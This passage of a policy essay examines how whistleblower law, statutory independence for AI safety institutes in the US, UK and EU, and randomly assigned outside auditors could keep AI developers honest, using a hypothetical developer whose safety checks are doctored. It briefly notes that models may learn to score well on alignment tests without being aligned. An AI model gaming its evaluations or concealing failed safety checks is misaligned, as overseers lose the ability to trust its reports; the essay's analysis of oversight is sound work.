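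In 2019, the channel for intelligence whistleblowers to reach Congress failed when the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint that an inspector general had found credible and urgent. The complaint concerned President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed, and Congress received the text about two weeks later, after heavy public pressure. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. For AI oversight, an official who receives a complaint should be able to tell a legislature about it directly, without permission from the agency that the complaint concerns.

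Government agencies can punish whistleblowers in a way private employers can't, by revoking their security clearances. Losing a clearance ends most careers in intelligence, and since 1988 the Supreme Court has largely kept judges from reviewing the merits of such decisions. Giving classified material to a journalist is a crime, and American law has no public-interest defence. The EU's Directive leaves classified information to national law, and Gitau and colleagues exclude such information from the public disclosures they want to protect.

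Employees of AI companies that work for the government have only partial protection. A 2013 federal law protects employees of contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing connected with a federal contract, but it exempts the intelligence agencies. SB 53 adds little because it has exceptions for federal activity and federal contracts. Anyone who works on a classified model needs a short list of people with clearance to report to, not all of whom answer to the president. The obvious candidates are the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees and a lawyer. The lawyer should already hold a clearance so that the employee does not have to ask the agency to approve one.

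### False reports and stolen secrets

Companies have fair reasons to worry about protected channels. An employee facing dismissal for poor work could file a report to make herself harder to fire. A rival could encourage a departing engineer to take technical documents and call it whistleblowing.

The safeguards against false reports are reasonably good. Protection depends on a belief that a court would consider reasonable, so an employee who invents a fault is not protected. SB 53 states that a temporary court order does not stop a developer from disciplining an employee for conduct unrelated to her claim. Agencies can also filter out frivolous reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and was still able to run its whistleblower programme.

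Leaks of technical secrets deserve more care, because a model's weights could be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That covers the engineer if she reports a violation of the safety framework, but probably not if she reports a danger that breaks no law. Congress should extend the protection to such dangers. In return, the law could reasonably limit her to disclosing what is necessary for the report. An analyst checking the doctored safety records needs the logs and the test instructions, but not the weights.

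### One engineer against a company, a government or both

If Marlow is hostile and the attorney general is honest, the engineer has a workable way to report, provided she is an employee and can point to a violation or a catastrophic danger. Marlow will try to identify her, offer a generous settlement and, if that fails, fire her and pay the resulting costs. Its best defence is to make sure few people see anything worth reporting. SB 53 gives the freelance tester and the unpaid evaluator no comparable way to report, so Marlow could move its most awkward tests to outsiders whom it can drop at will.

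A hostile federal government can do less to the whistleblower while SB 53 is in force, because California's attorney general does not answer to the president. If Congress displaced the state's AI rules, she would keep her right under California's general law to report violations, but Marlow would have far fewer rules to violate. Under the federal bill, she must first complain to the secretary of labor and can take the case to a jury only if the secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days. A secretary who wanted to protect Marlow could reject the complaint on day 100, leaving her with an appeal to judges who would mostly review the department's record. The bill could prevent this by letting her go to court from the first day.

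When the company and the government work together, the engineer's citizenship may matter more than the strength of her evidence. Many people at frontier laboratories hold visas that depend on their employer. Marlow can stop sponsoring hers, and immigration officials can refuse to let her stay while her case continues. Gitau and colleagues would require the Department of Homeland Security to grant whistleblowers work permits for up to two years, but in this case she has to fear the department too. A colleague who is an American citizen with enough savings could still go to a judge, an opposition member of Congress or a newspaper. Any of these would then need someone with the skill to test the model and the freedom to publish the result.

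## Legal independence for government safety institutes

Many of the people outside the AI companies who are skilled enough to check the engineer's claim work for government safety institutes. An institute could rerun Marlow's doctored checks and tell the utilities what it found, but a minister could order it not to. Whether its director can refuse depends on the institute's basis in law, and the American and British institutes have almost none. Their governments set them up by administrative decision and can rename, move, shrink or close them the same way.

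### What a statute can protect

| What the law fixes | Pressure it blocks | What someone could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment: required qualifications and the legislature's consent | Installing a loyalist or a developer's ally | Leaving the post empty and using an acting director |
| Term: a set number of years | Threatening not to renew the director's contract | Waiting for the term to end |
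| Removal: only for stated reasons, after notice | Dismissing the director over an unwelcome finding | Inventing a reason, or ignoring the rule |
| Budget: several years' money, or a levy on developers | Starving the institute | Persuading the legislature to cut it |
| Staff: the institute alone hires and reassigns | Moving its experts elsewhere or freezing recruitment | Hiring them away at higher pay |
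| Access: a right to test models and read logs | A developer's refusal to cooperate | Supplying a different version of the model |
| Publication: a duty to publish by a deadline | An order to keep quiet | Classifying the finding as secret |
| Court: a right to sue with its own lawyers | Breaches of the other seven protections | Dragging the case out |

Most of these protections restrain the government. Access is the main exception, because there the developer is the one likely to refuse.

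If the law merely allows the institute to publish, a minister can keep postponing a report. If the law requires publication within 60 days, a minister who wants to delay a report past that deadline has to tell an official to break the law, which gives the official good grounds to refuse.

In the United States, the Justice Department normally represents federal agencies in court. If the White House withheld an institute's money, the institute would therefore need the attorney general's help to sue the White House, unless Congress had authorized it to use its own lawyers in court.

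The protections also depend on one another. A director who is protected from dismissal still can't test Marlow's model if the ministry has reassigned her engineers.

### The American institute since 2023

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus from "safety" to "innovation", according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Congress did not vote on the change because no law had fixed the institute's name or purpose. A new name is weak evidence of capture, because Britain's institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name four months earlier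 and went on testing models and publishing results.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Straight Arrow News reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. The administration was then in open conflict with the company, which had refused to agree to the Pentagon using its technology for all lawful purposes. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, and *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while he was still onboarding. On either account, the department could drop its choice within days without giving a public reason.

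The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In June, while he was in charge, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models until they had put a new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and sharing results with other agencies. The order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Some officials thought it gave CAISI's existing work to a new group.

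Fall resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). By October the institute had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration was by then planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office there. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, adds that the commerce secretary had invited the same two men to co-manage the institute six months earlier.

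On November 8, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials at the institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story's sources were two former government officials, who would not give their names because they feared repercussions for current staff. The institute still had no permanent head and was not publishing, although members of Congress had been asking why since August. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives. That would cover 18 people at the median pay reported for Anthropic's engineers, with no money left for computers.

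There are reasonable arguments for moving the institute closer to the White House. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the move was needed. Others told the Associated Press that it could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. People in power can easily ignore a report from a small unit with an acting director, whereas an adviser who sees the president's staff every morning might get a dangerous release postponed. But advisers have to stay welcome to keep that access, and testers sometimes have to report findings the White House doesn't want to hear. The administration could have had both access and independence by sending a liaison officer to the White House and leaving the institute free to publish.

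The evidence does not show that anyone buried a particular bad result. The June instruction reportedly covered every public report, and officials had a plausible worry about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the pause was meant to last while an executive order took effect, and it was still in place five months later. The institute may still be finding facts that officials dislike, but it can't tell the public about them. Under the test for capture by a government, this counts as a failure regardless of motive.

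### What the Supreme Court took away

The obvious remedy is for-cause removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Since the 1935 decision *Humphrey's Executor*, Congress had been able to give this protection to the heads of many agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, had five commissioners with seven-year terms whom the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

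In March 2025 President Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the statutory grounds for removal. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

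In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to a single president, that officials who use this power are his assistants, and that he must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considers executive. Dozens of other agencies do similar things under similar protections from dismissal. They include the bodies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe toys, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes.

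On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four against letting the president remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continued. He had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. According to Paul Weiss, a law firm, the Court held that she was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It also held that the central bank's independence follows a tradition dating to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which operated outside presidential control. The ruling is provisional. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that the president may try again after giving her proper notice.

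A safety institute founded in 2023 has no such tradition to rely on, but it could argue that it exercises no executive power, since the Court left room for offices that don't. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) quotes the Court's rule of thumb that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". An institute that only tests models companies submit voluntarily and publishes its findings doesn't obviously do that. Congress could give its director for-cause protection and have a fair chance of defending the rule in court.

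That chance would shrink if Congress also let the institute demand logs from Marlow or fine it for refusing. American law may therefore force Congress to choose between making the institute harder for presidents to dismiss and giving it power to compel companies. Congress could have a protected institute test and publish while a separate office compels access. But the president would control that office and could tell it not to ask Marlow for anything.

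The Court also said nothing definite about "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. The director of CAISSI is probably one, if the post counts as an office at all. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court had upheld removal protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. The Congressional Research Service treats the question of whether inferior officers can still be protected as open, but *A President Unbound*, an essay published by the California Law Review, argues that the Court effectively overruled other cases along with *Humphrey's Executor*. Even if the protection survives, the president can still replace the commerce secretary with someone who will obstruct the director's work.

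### What Congress can still write

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that the decision does not affect. Congress can require Senate confirmation for an official, set procedures an agency must follow, set a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present), and require more than a simple majority in votes. The Service warns that quorum and supermajority rules can make an agency slow or unable to act.

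That drawback can become useful for a safety institute if the rules apply to withholding findings instead of publishing them. Suppose Congress created a board of five Senate-confirmed members and required four votes to publish a finding. Two members loyal to the president could then suppress Marlow's case. If every finding were instead published after 60 days unless four members voted to withhold it, two independent members could get the case published. The president could dismiss those two, but the remaining three would be one vote short of withholding anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

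A sixty-day deadline for publishing a report still relies on staff who will meet it even if the White House tells them not to publish. Congress should let outsiders, such as utilities, sue for an overdue report, much as anyone can already sue for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The president could still block publication by having the report classified, since the president largely controls classification and judges are reluctant to question it.

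Congress could also place the institute in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, is led by an official who serves a 15-year term and whom the president can't dismiss. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that the GAO's head may not execute the law, so an institute modelled on the GAO could test and publish but not give orders. It would also depend on cooperation. In 2025 the White House budget office publicly told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate at all with GAO" (Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*). Congress itself could end the institute's funding, as it did in 1995 with its own Office of Technology Assessment, which then closed.

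A president can veto any of these laws. Justice Gorsuch made a similar point in *Slaughter* about taking powers back from agencies, which he thought would probably require a veto-proof majority. A president who expects to leave office soon, or who doubts that his party will win the next election, has more reason to sign them.

### The House bill against the list

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the two preemption proposals, wrote the bill, which would name the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

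The main benefit of establishing the institute by statute is that an administration could no longer close it or rewrite its purpose with a memo, since only Congress can repeal a statute. This would probably have prevented the renamings of 2025 and 2026, or at least made them unofficial.

The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which would double the current budget but still be only about a quarter of the British institute's. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately each year, and a hostile majority could appropriate less. Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman promised to work on the number.

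The bill caps how many "critical technical experts" the institute may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. The cap helps a hostile developer, because a team fully occupied with other companies' models has no time for that developer's models.

Roll Call's coverage of the bill mentions no provisions on the director's term or removal, a duty to publish, or a right to sue. If the bill lacks these, it would not have kept Burns in his job, stopped officials from pausing the reports, or kept three senior staff out of the White House. A sentence requiring the institute to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time would do more for its independence than another $10 million. It would also avoid the constitutional problems over removal, because it would impose a duty on the institute without restricting the president's choice of who carries it out.

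### When a president breaks the removal rule

Inspectors general are the closest American precedent for a body that investigates the government from inside. They audit federal departments and investigate fraud and misconduct. The president can remove one, but must by law give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed reason specific to the case. Congress added the requirement for a detailed reason in 2022, after Trump removed five inspectors general or acting ones in 2020.

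On January 24, 2025, a group of inspectors general received identical two-sentence emails dismissing them immediately because of "changing priorities". Nobody had given the notice or reasons required by law. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), published by the campaign group Public Citizen, puts the number dismissed that day at 17, rising to 21 by March 2026. Dorgelo and colleagues count 15 dismissals in the first week, out of 25 Senate-confirmed inspectors general then serving.

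Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found the breach of the law "obvious" but did not reinstate them. She reasoned that the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

The 30-day notice rule failed partly because of how Congress wrote it. It sets a procedure for dismissing an inspector general but hardly limits the reasons the president may give, so a court that enforced it could offer only another month in the job. An inspector general could have used that month to finish a report, and Congress could have used it to object. Under a better rule, a dismissal without notice would have no effect, and the official would keep her salary, office and access to records until the 30 days ended. After *Slaughter*, it is uncertain whether the Supreme Court would allow even that.

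Political pressure in 1981 achieved more than the lawsuit did. President Reagan dismissed every presidentially appointed inspector general on his first day in office, but after criticism from both parties he reappointed five of them within about two months.

Some later dismissals came soon after unwelcome findings. On February 10, 2025, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development warned that staff cuts had weakened oversight of $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid, and Trump fired him the next day. In May the acting inspector general at the Education Department told Congress that the department was withholding documents from her, and she lost the post within two weeks.

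Officials can keep their jobs but lose the access, staff and money they need to do them. In March 2026 the inspector general for Homeland Security told Congress that the department had denied or revoked his office's access to at least eight databases. Pasternak calculates that total staffing at inspectors general's offices fell by about 12%. When the budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general, more than two dozen of their websites went offline, along with the pages where whistleblowers could file reports. A safety institute should therefore deposit copies of its findings with a library or university that its government does not fund.

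The dismissals and the missing notices are not in doubt, but both of these accounts come from critics of the administration. Dorgelo worked in President Biden's budget office. She and her colleagues argue that the remaining inspectors general went quiet out of fear. They cite a whistleblower's claim that the acting inspector general for Social Security had an informal policy of not criticising Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency. The silence may have other causes, since thorough investigations take months and the offices had lost staff.

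### Britain's institute inside a ministry

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more money than its American counterpart but hardly any more legal basis. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) notes that AISI has no statutory power and that developers deal with it voluntarily. Ministers can also move it within government. A new government reorganised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and four months later, when the institute's directors published de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's website still placed it in that department.

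The British institute has still done well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with recruiting strong researchers despite paying less than the private sector. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But they also think the institute's early access to new models is under threat because it depends on developers' goodwill. If a developer such as Marlow dislikes one report, it can send the next model late or not at all, and the institute's staff know this when they write the report.

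Two parliamentary committees called for stronger law in the autumn of 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wants an AI Bill and a single independent regulator established by statute. The regulator would write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. It could also pull systems off the market, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). In July 2024 ministers had promised legislation on the most powerful models, but more than two years later they had not introduced a bill.

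In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and of a power to restrict or halt their deployment. It also insisted that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. The two committees' positions are compatible if one body establishes the facts and the response is left to ministers or to a regulator applying rules that Parliament has approved.

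One good reason to keep a new regulator separate from AISI is that developers show the institute unreleased models partly because it can't punish them. NASA likewise can't punish the pilots who send it safety reports. A legal right of access would make developers' goodwill less necessary, but engineers explain a model's oddities more freely to a researcher than to someone who can punish their company. A separate regulator would, however, need its own technical staff or have to rely on whatever AISI chose to tell it.

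Parliament has far more freedom than Congress to protect such a body, because Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the official economic forecasts, is a useful model. The chancellor appoints its chair, but a committee of the Commons can veto the appointment or a dismissal. The law also gives the office a right to government information and a duty to publish. A bill of a page or two could give AISI the same protections. A government with a majority could later repeal them, but only by a public vote.

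### The EU's AI Office and its privacy regulators

The EU has given its AI Office stronger powers than either institute but very little independence. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and, if necessary, restrict them or order them off the market. National governments may not give commissioners instructions, which protects the office from any single government. But nothing comparable protects it from the commissioners, who also want European AI companies to grow and may be negotiating trade with the United States at the same time.

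The Act is stricter with the member states, whose enforcement authorities must act independently, impartially and without bias. It also creates a scientific panel of independent experts who may not take instructions from anyone. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the office decides whether to act.

Data protection authorities, which enforce Europe's privacy law, have nearly everything on the list. The General Data Protection Regulation requires them to act with "complete independence". Their members serve for at least four years and can lose their posts only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Each authority chooses its own staff, has a separate public budget, can enter a company's premises and see its data, publishes an annual report and can go to court. The EU could copy these rules for the AI Office almost line by line,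 although it would first have to move the office out of the Commission.

Hungary tested the older version of these rules when it replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority under a new head on January 1, 2012. The commissioner, András Jóri, had started a six-year term in September 2008, so his term ended almost three years early. Hungary argued that it was reorganising the system. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), decided in April 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state may change its institutions but must let the person in charge serve the full term. Otherwise, the threat of ending the term early could lead a commissioner to comply in advance with the government's wishes.

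The court agreed with Jóri, but he did not return to the job. By the time of the judgment, 27 of the 33 months he had lost had already passed. In this kind of case, the court can only declare that a state has broken EU law. The state must then correct the breach, and the Commission can ask for fines if it does not. This process may deter the next government, but it could not restore the two years Hungarians had spent without the supervisor they were supposed to have.

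The case also shows that a removal rule needs a clause on reorganisation. A government that can't dismiss a director may instead abolish her office and create a replacement. The statute should provide that the director heads any successor body for the rest of her original term.

### The case for letting politicians dismiss them

*Slaughter* contains a serious democratic argument against legal independence. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an agency. If the president can dismiss the agency's head, voters know whom to blame when the agency fails, and the Court thinks this is the only way officials answer to the public. It adds that agencies free of presidential control often end up more obedient to Congress. People who distrust AI safety officials can add that a protected director might exaggerate risks to enlarge her budget without anyone being able to stop her.

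The argument is stronger for officials who decide how much risk the public must accept than for officials who report what a test found. Voters cannot punish a president for letting a dangerous model into the water system unless they know the model was dangerous, so a president who can suppress the test result escapes the accountability that the Court describes. The most sensible division leaves the decision to withdraw Marlow's model with someone voters can hold accountable and protects the people who test it.

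Fixed terms can let elections change a board's membership even when its members are protected from dismissal. The FTC had five seats and seven-year terms. If the terms are evenly staggered, a seat opens about every 17 months, so a president who dismisses nobody still fills nearly three of the five in four years. With ten-year terms, a seat opens every two years and a president fills two, so changing the majority takes two elections. Non-renewable terms would remove members' temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment.

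A legislative committee could also review the institute's work by questioning the director in public twice a year and commissioning outside experts to repeat a sample of its tests, which would expose exaggeration as well as timidity. Sunset clauses, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, are riskier. They force a debate, but they also let a hostile majority close the institute by doing nothing, which attracts little blame. It would be safer to require a vote every five years and let the institute continue if the vote doesn't happen.

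Independence from ministers does not protect a regulator from industry, and may make things worse, because the one official who could have dismissed a captured regulator no longer can. California's constitution gives members of its Public Utilities Commission six-year terms, and only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of both houses, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. Emails made public in 2014 showed that executives of the power company PG&E had lobbied commission staff over which judge would hear a rate case, and the governor had no power to fire the commissioners over it.

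Britain's Parliament set up ARIA, a research funder rather than a safety institute, by statute to have unusual freedom from ministers. In 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah's letter to the AI minister, published by the House of Commons, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by recusal. The letter is not evidence that Clifford did anything improper.

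The law can deal with most of this through ordinary conflict-of-interest rules. It could ban directors and senior testers from holding shares in a developer or working for one at the same time, require them to publish their meetings with companies, and make them wait two years after leaving before joining one. The government would have to pay them during the wait, or few good engineers would accept the job. Rules fixed in advance are also fairer than the treatment of Burns, because an administration free to exclude a candidate over ties to a company it is in dispute with is also free to appoint one with ties to a company it likes.

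### Against each hostile actor

If Marlow is hostile and the government is honest, a legal right of access helps most. Today Marlow could refuse to give its unreleased model to either the American or the British institute. With a right of access and a court to enforce it, either institute could demand the logs and rerun the checks. Marlow would then try slower methods, such as lobbying for a cap on experts or offering the institute's best analyst three times her salary. A levy on developers would help the institute resist both, provided the legislature set the rate and the companies could not withhold payment.

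The best protection against a hostile government varies by country. Congress probably can't protect the head of an agency with power over companies from removal, so American reformers should focus on automatic publication and outsiders' right to sue for the reports. US states have more freedom, because *Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution and does not govern how California or New York organises its own officials. A Californian testing institute could therefore have the removal protection that a federal one may lack. In Britain, Parliament could fully protect AISI if a government were willing to bind itself. In the EU, the weak point is the Commission's control of its own office.

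When Marlow and the government work together, even a perfectly protected director may have little to test. Marlow withholds the logs, and the ministry responsible for enforcing access makes excuses to delay. The director can sue if the law gives her lawyers, and in the meantime she can buy and test the released model. She would discover the doctored checks only if that version repeated the behaviour. Only somebody already inside the company could see the original logs in time, and some private examiners now work there.

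## Outside examiners and who pays them

Marlow's executives might welcome an outside examiner. A favourable report from a respected group would reassure the water utilities, and no law requires Marlow to accept an unfavourable one. California's legislators dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as a gap in Britain. Developers therefore choose their own examiners, decide what to show them and often offer to pay them. An examiner who reports the doctored safety checks could lose the fee, the access and future invitations.

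OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This rule protects an assessor's fee for the current job but not for the next one. Suppose an examiner makes $1 million a year in profit from an AI developer that would renew the contract with 90% probability after a favourable report and 30% after a damaging one. Reporting damaging findings honestly would then cost the examiner an expected $600,000, even though the contract doesn't tie payment to results. Financial auditors have long faced the same temptation. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved the accounts, and Enron collapsed the following year.

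### Selection, payment, access and publication

An examiner's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, what access the developer must give it, and who controls what it publishes. A developer can give up control over one of these and keep control over the other three.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has largely solved the problem of depending on developers for money. It took no money from Anthropic for an assessment in autumn 2026, although it used free tokens (units of model use), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing one developer's goodwill. But Anthropic chose METR, granted it access and could redact what it wrote.

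A developer that chooses its own examiner can get a lenient one without bribing anybody. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is right, but the conclusion is too strong, because METR has since published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Friendship could still affect which questions an examiner thinks of asking.

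### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying outside examiners comes from factories in western India. Gujarat required its more polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the board to test a different system over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new rules and kept the other 240 under the old system. At the 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery instead of letting the plants choose them, and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then went back to some plants and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by being accurate.

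Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so a few bad firms can't explain the old results. The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

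Because the researchers changed several rules together, they couldn't say how much each contributed. The rules probably reinforce one another. Suppose a false report wins an auditor $1 million in future business, and losing its licence costs it $4 million. Repeat visits must then expose more than one false report in four to make lying unprofitable. If a lottery decides who audits the plant next year, the plant can offer the auditor much less future business. If that reduces the gain to $100,000, repeat visits only have to expose more than one false report in 40.

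### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same, and a legislature could copy all three remedies. A second team could rerun the maintenance tests on a frozen copy of Marlow's model and compare results with the first team. Marlow would have to keep that copy and let the second team use it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. An examiner also has to test the software around the model, since a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one.

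The biggest difference is measurement. A probe in a chimney produces a number that can be compared with a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Two honest teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a repeat visit wouldn't show that either had lied.

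Repeat checks should work much better on plain facts. The logs show whether Marlow's model failed a safety check and whether someone or something changed the record afterwards. A second examiner can also establish whether a company ran the tests it described and followed its safety framework. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that an evaluator can verify or falsify, which would let a second examiner check more of the work.

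Gujarat's plants also couldn't refuse an audit, and there were hundreds of them, so an auditor with a guaranteed fee had little reason to worry about displeasing one. There are only a few frontier developers, and they can currently refuse to be audited. The pollution board could also impose heavy penalties on a plant, so honest readings could have consequences. An honest finding about Marlow would do less good if nobody had the power to act on it.

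### A clearinghouse between developers and auditors

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They want Congress to create a federal body between developers and auditors. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them directly, and assign them to developers. Fees from developers that opt in would pay for the system and help new auditing firms get started.

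Under this scheme, Marlow would pay the clearinghouse instead of the auditor and would not know in advance which firm would audit it. The clearinghouse would also assign the firm's next job, so the firm would have much less reason to please Marlow. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with the auditing of public companies, whose auditors answer to a board overseen by the government. They prefer private auditors partly because the Supreme Court has made federal agencies easier for a president to control, although the clearinghouse would be exposed to the same control.

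Auditors should be assigned at random from qualified firms with no recent ties to the developer, because the developer could lobby an official who chose the firm, even a neutral one. The clearinghouse would also need repeat audits, because an auditor with no hope of another contract may still be lazy or want a job with the developer.

The weakest part of the proposal is that membership is voluntary. A hostile developer will stay out, or join while its models look safe and leave after the first bad report. Customers could counter this by buying only from members. If the water utilities did so, Marlow would have to join, and the federal government could adopt the same rule for its own purchases. Membership could also run for five years at a time, with the fees due in advance, so that leaving early would save no money and would attract attention. Compulsory membership would be simpler and better,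 if Congress would pass it.

Congress has considered this kind of reform before. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and generous ratings of mortgage securities helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for Al Franken's plan to have a board assign agencies to rate complex securities. Negotiators replaced the plan with a study before the Dodd-Frank Act passed, and the SEC never adopted it. An AI clearinghouse could easily fail in the same way, since the firms with the most to lose would have years to lobby over its rules.

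### Examiners inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have let outside examiners into their offices. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). It said that it can't publish all safety-relevant information, because some would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can study the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR doesn't need Anthropic's consent to publish, as EconoTimes reports, but Anthropic can demand redactions within preset categories and decides what falls into them.

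OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms of earlier contracts, which OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed its written approval before publishing, and anything they learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential. The new terms are better, though each assessor has its own set.

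| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
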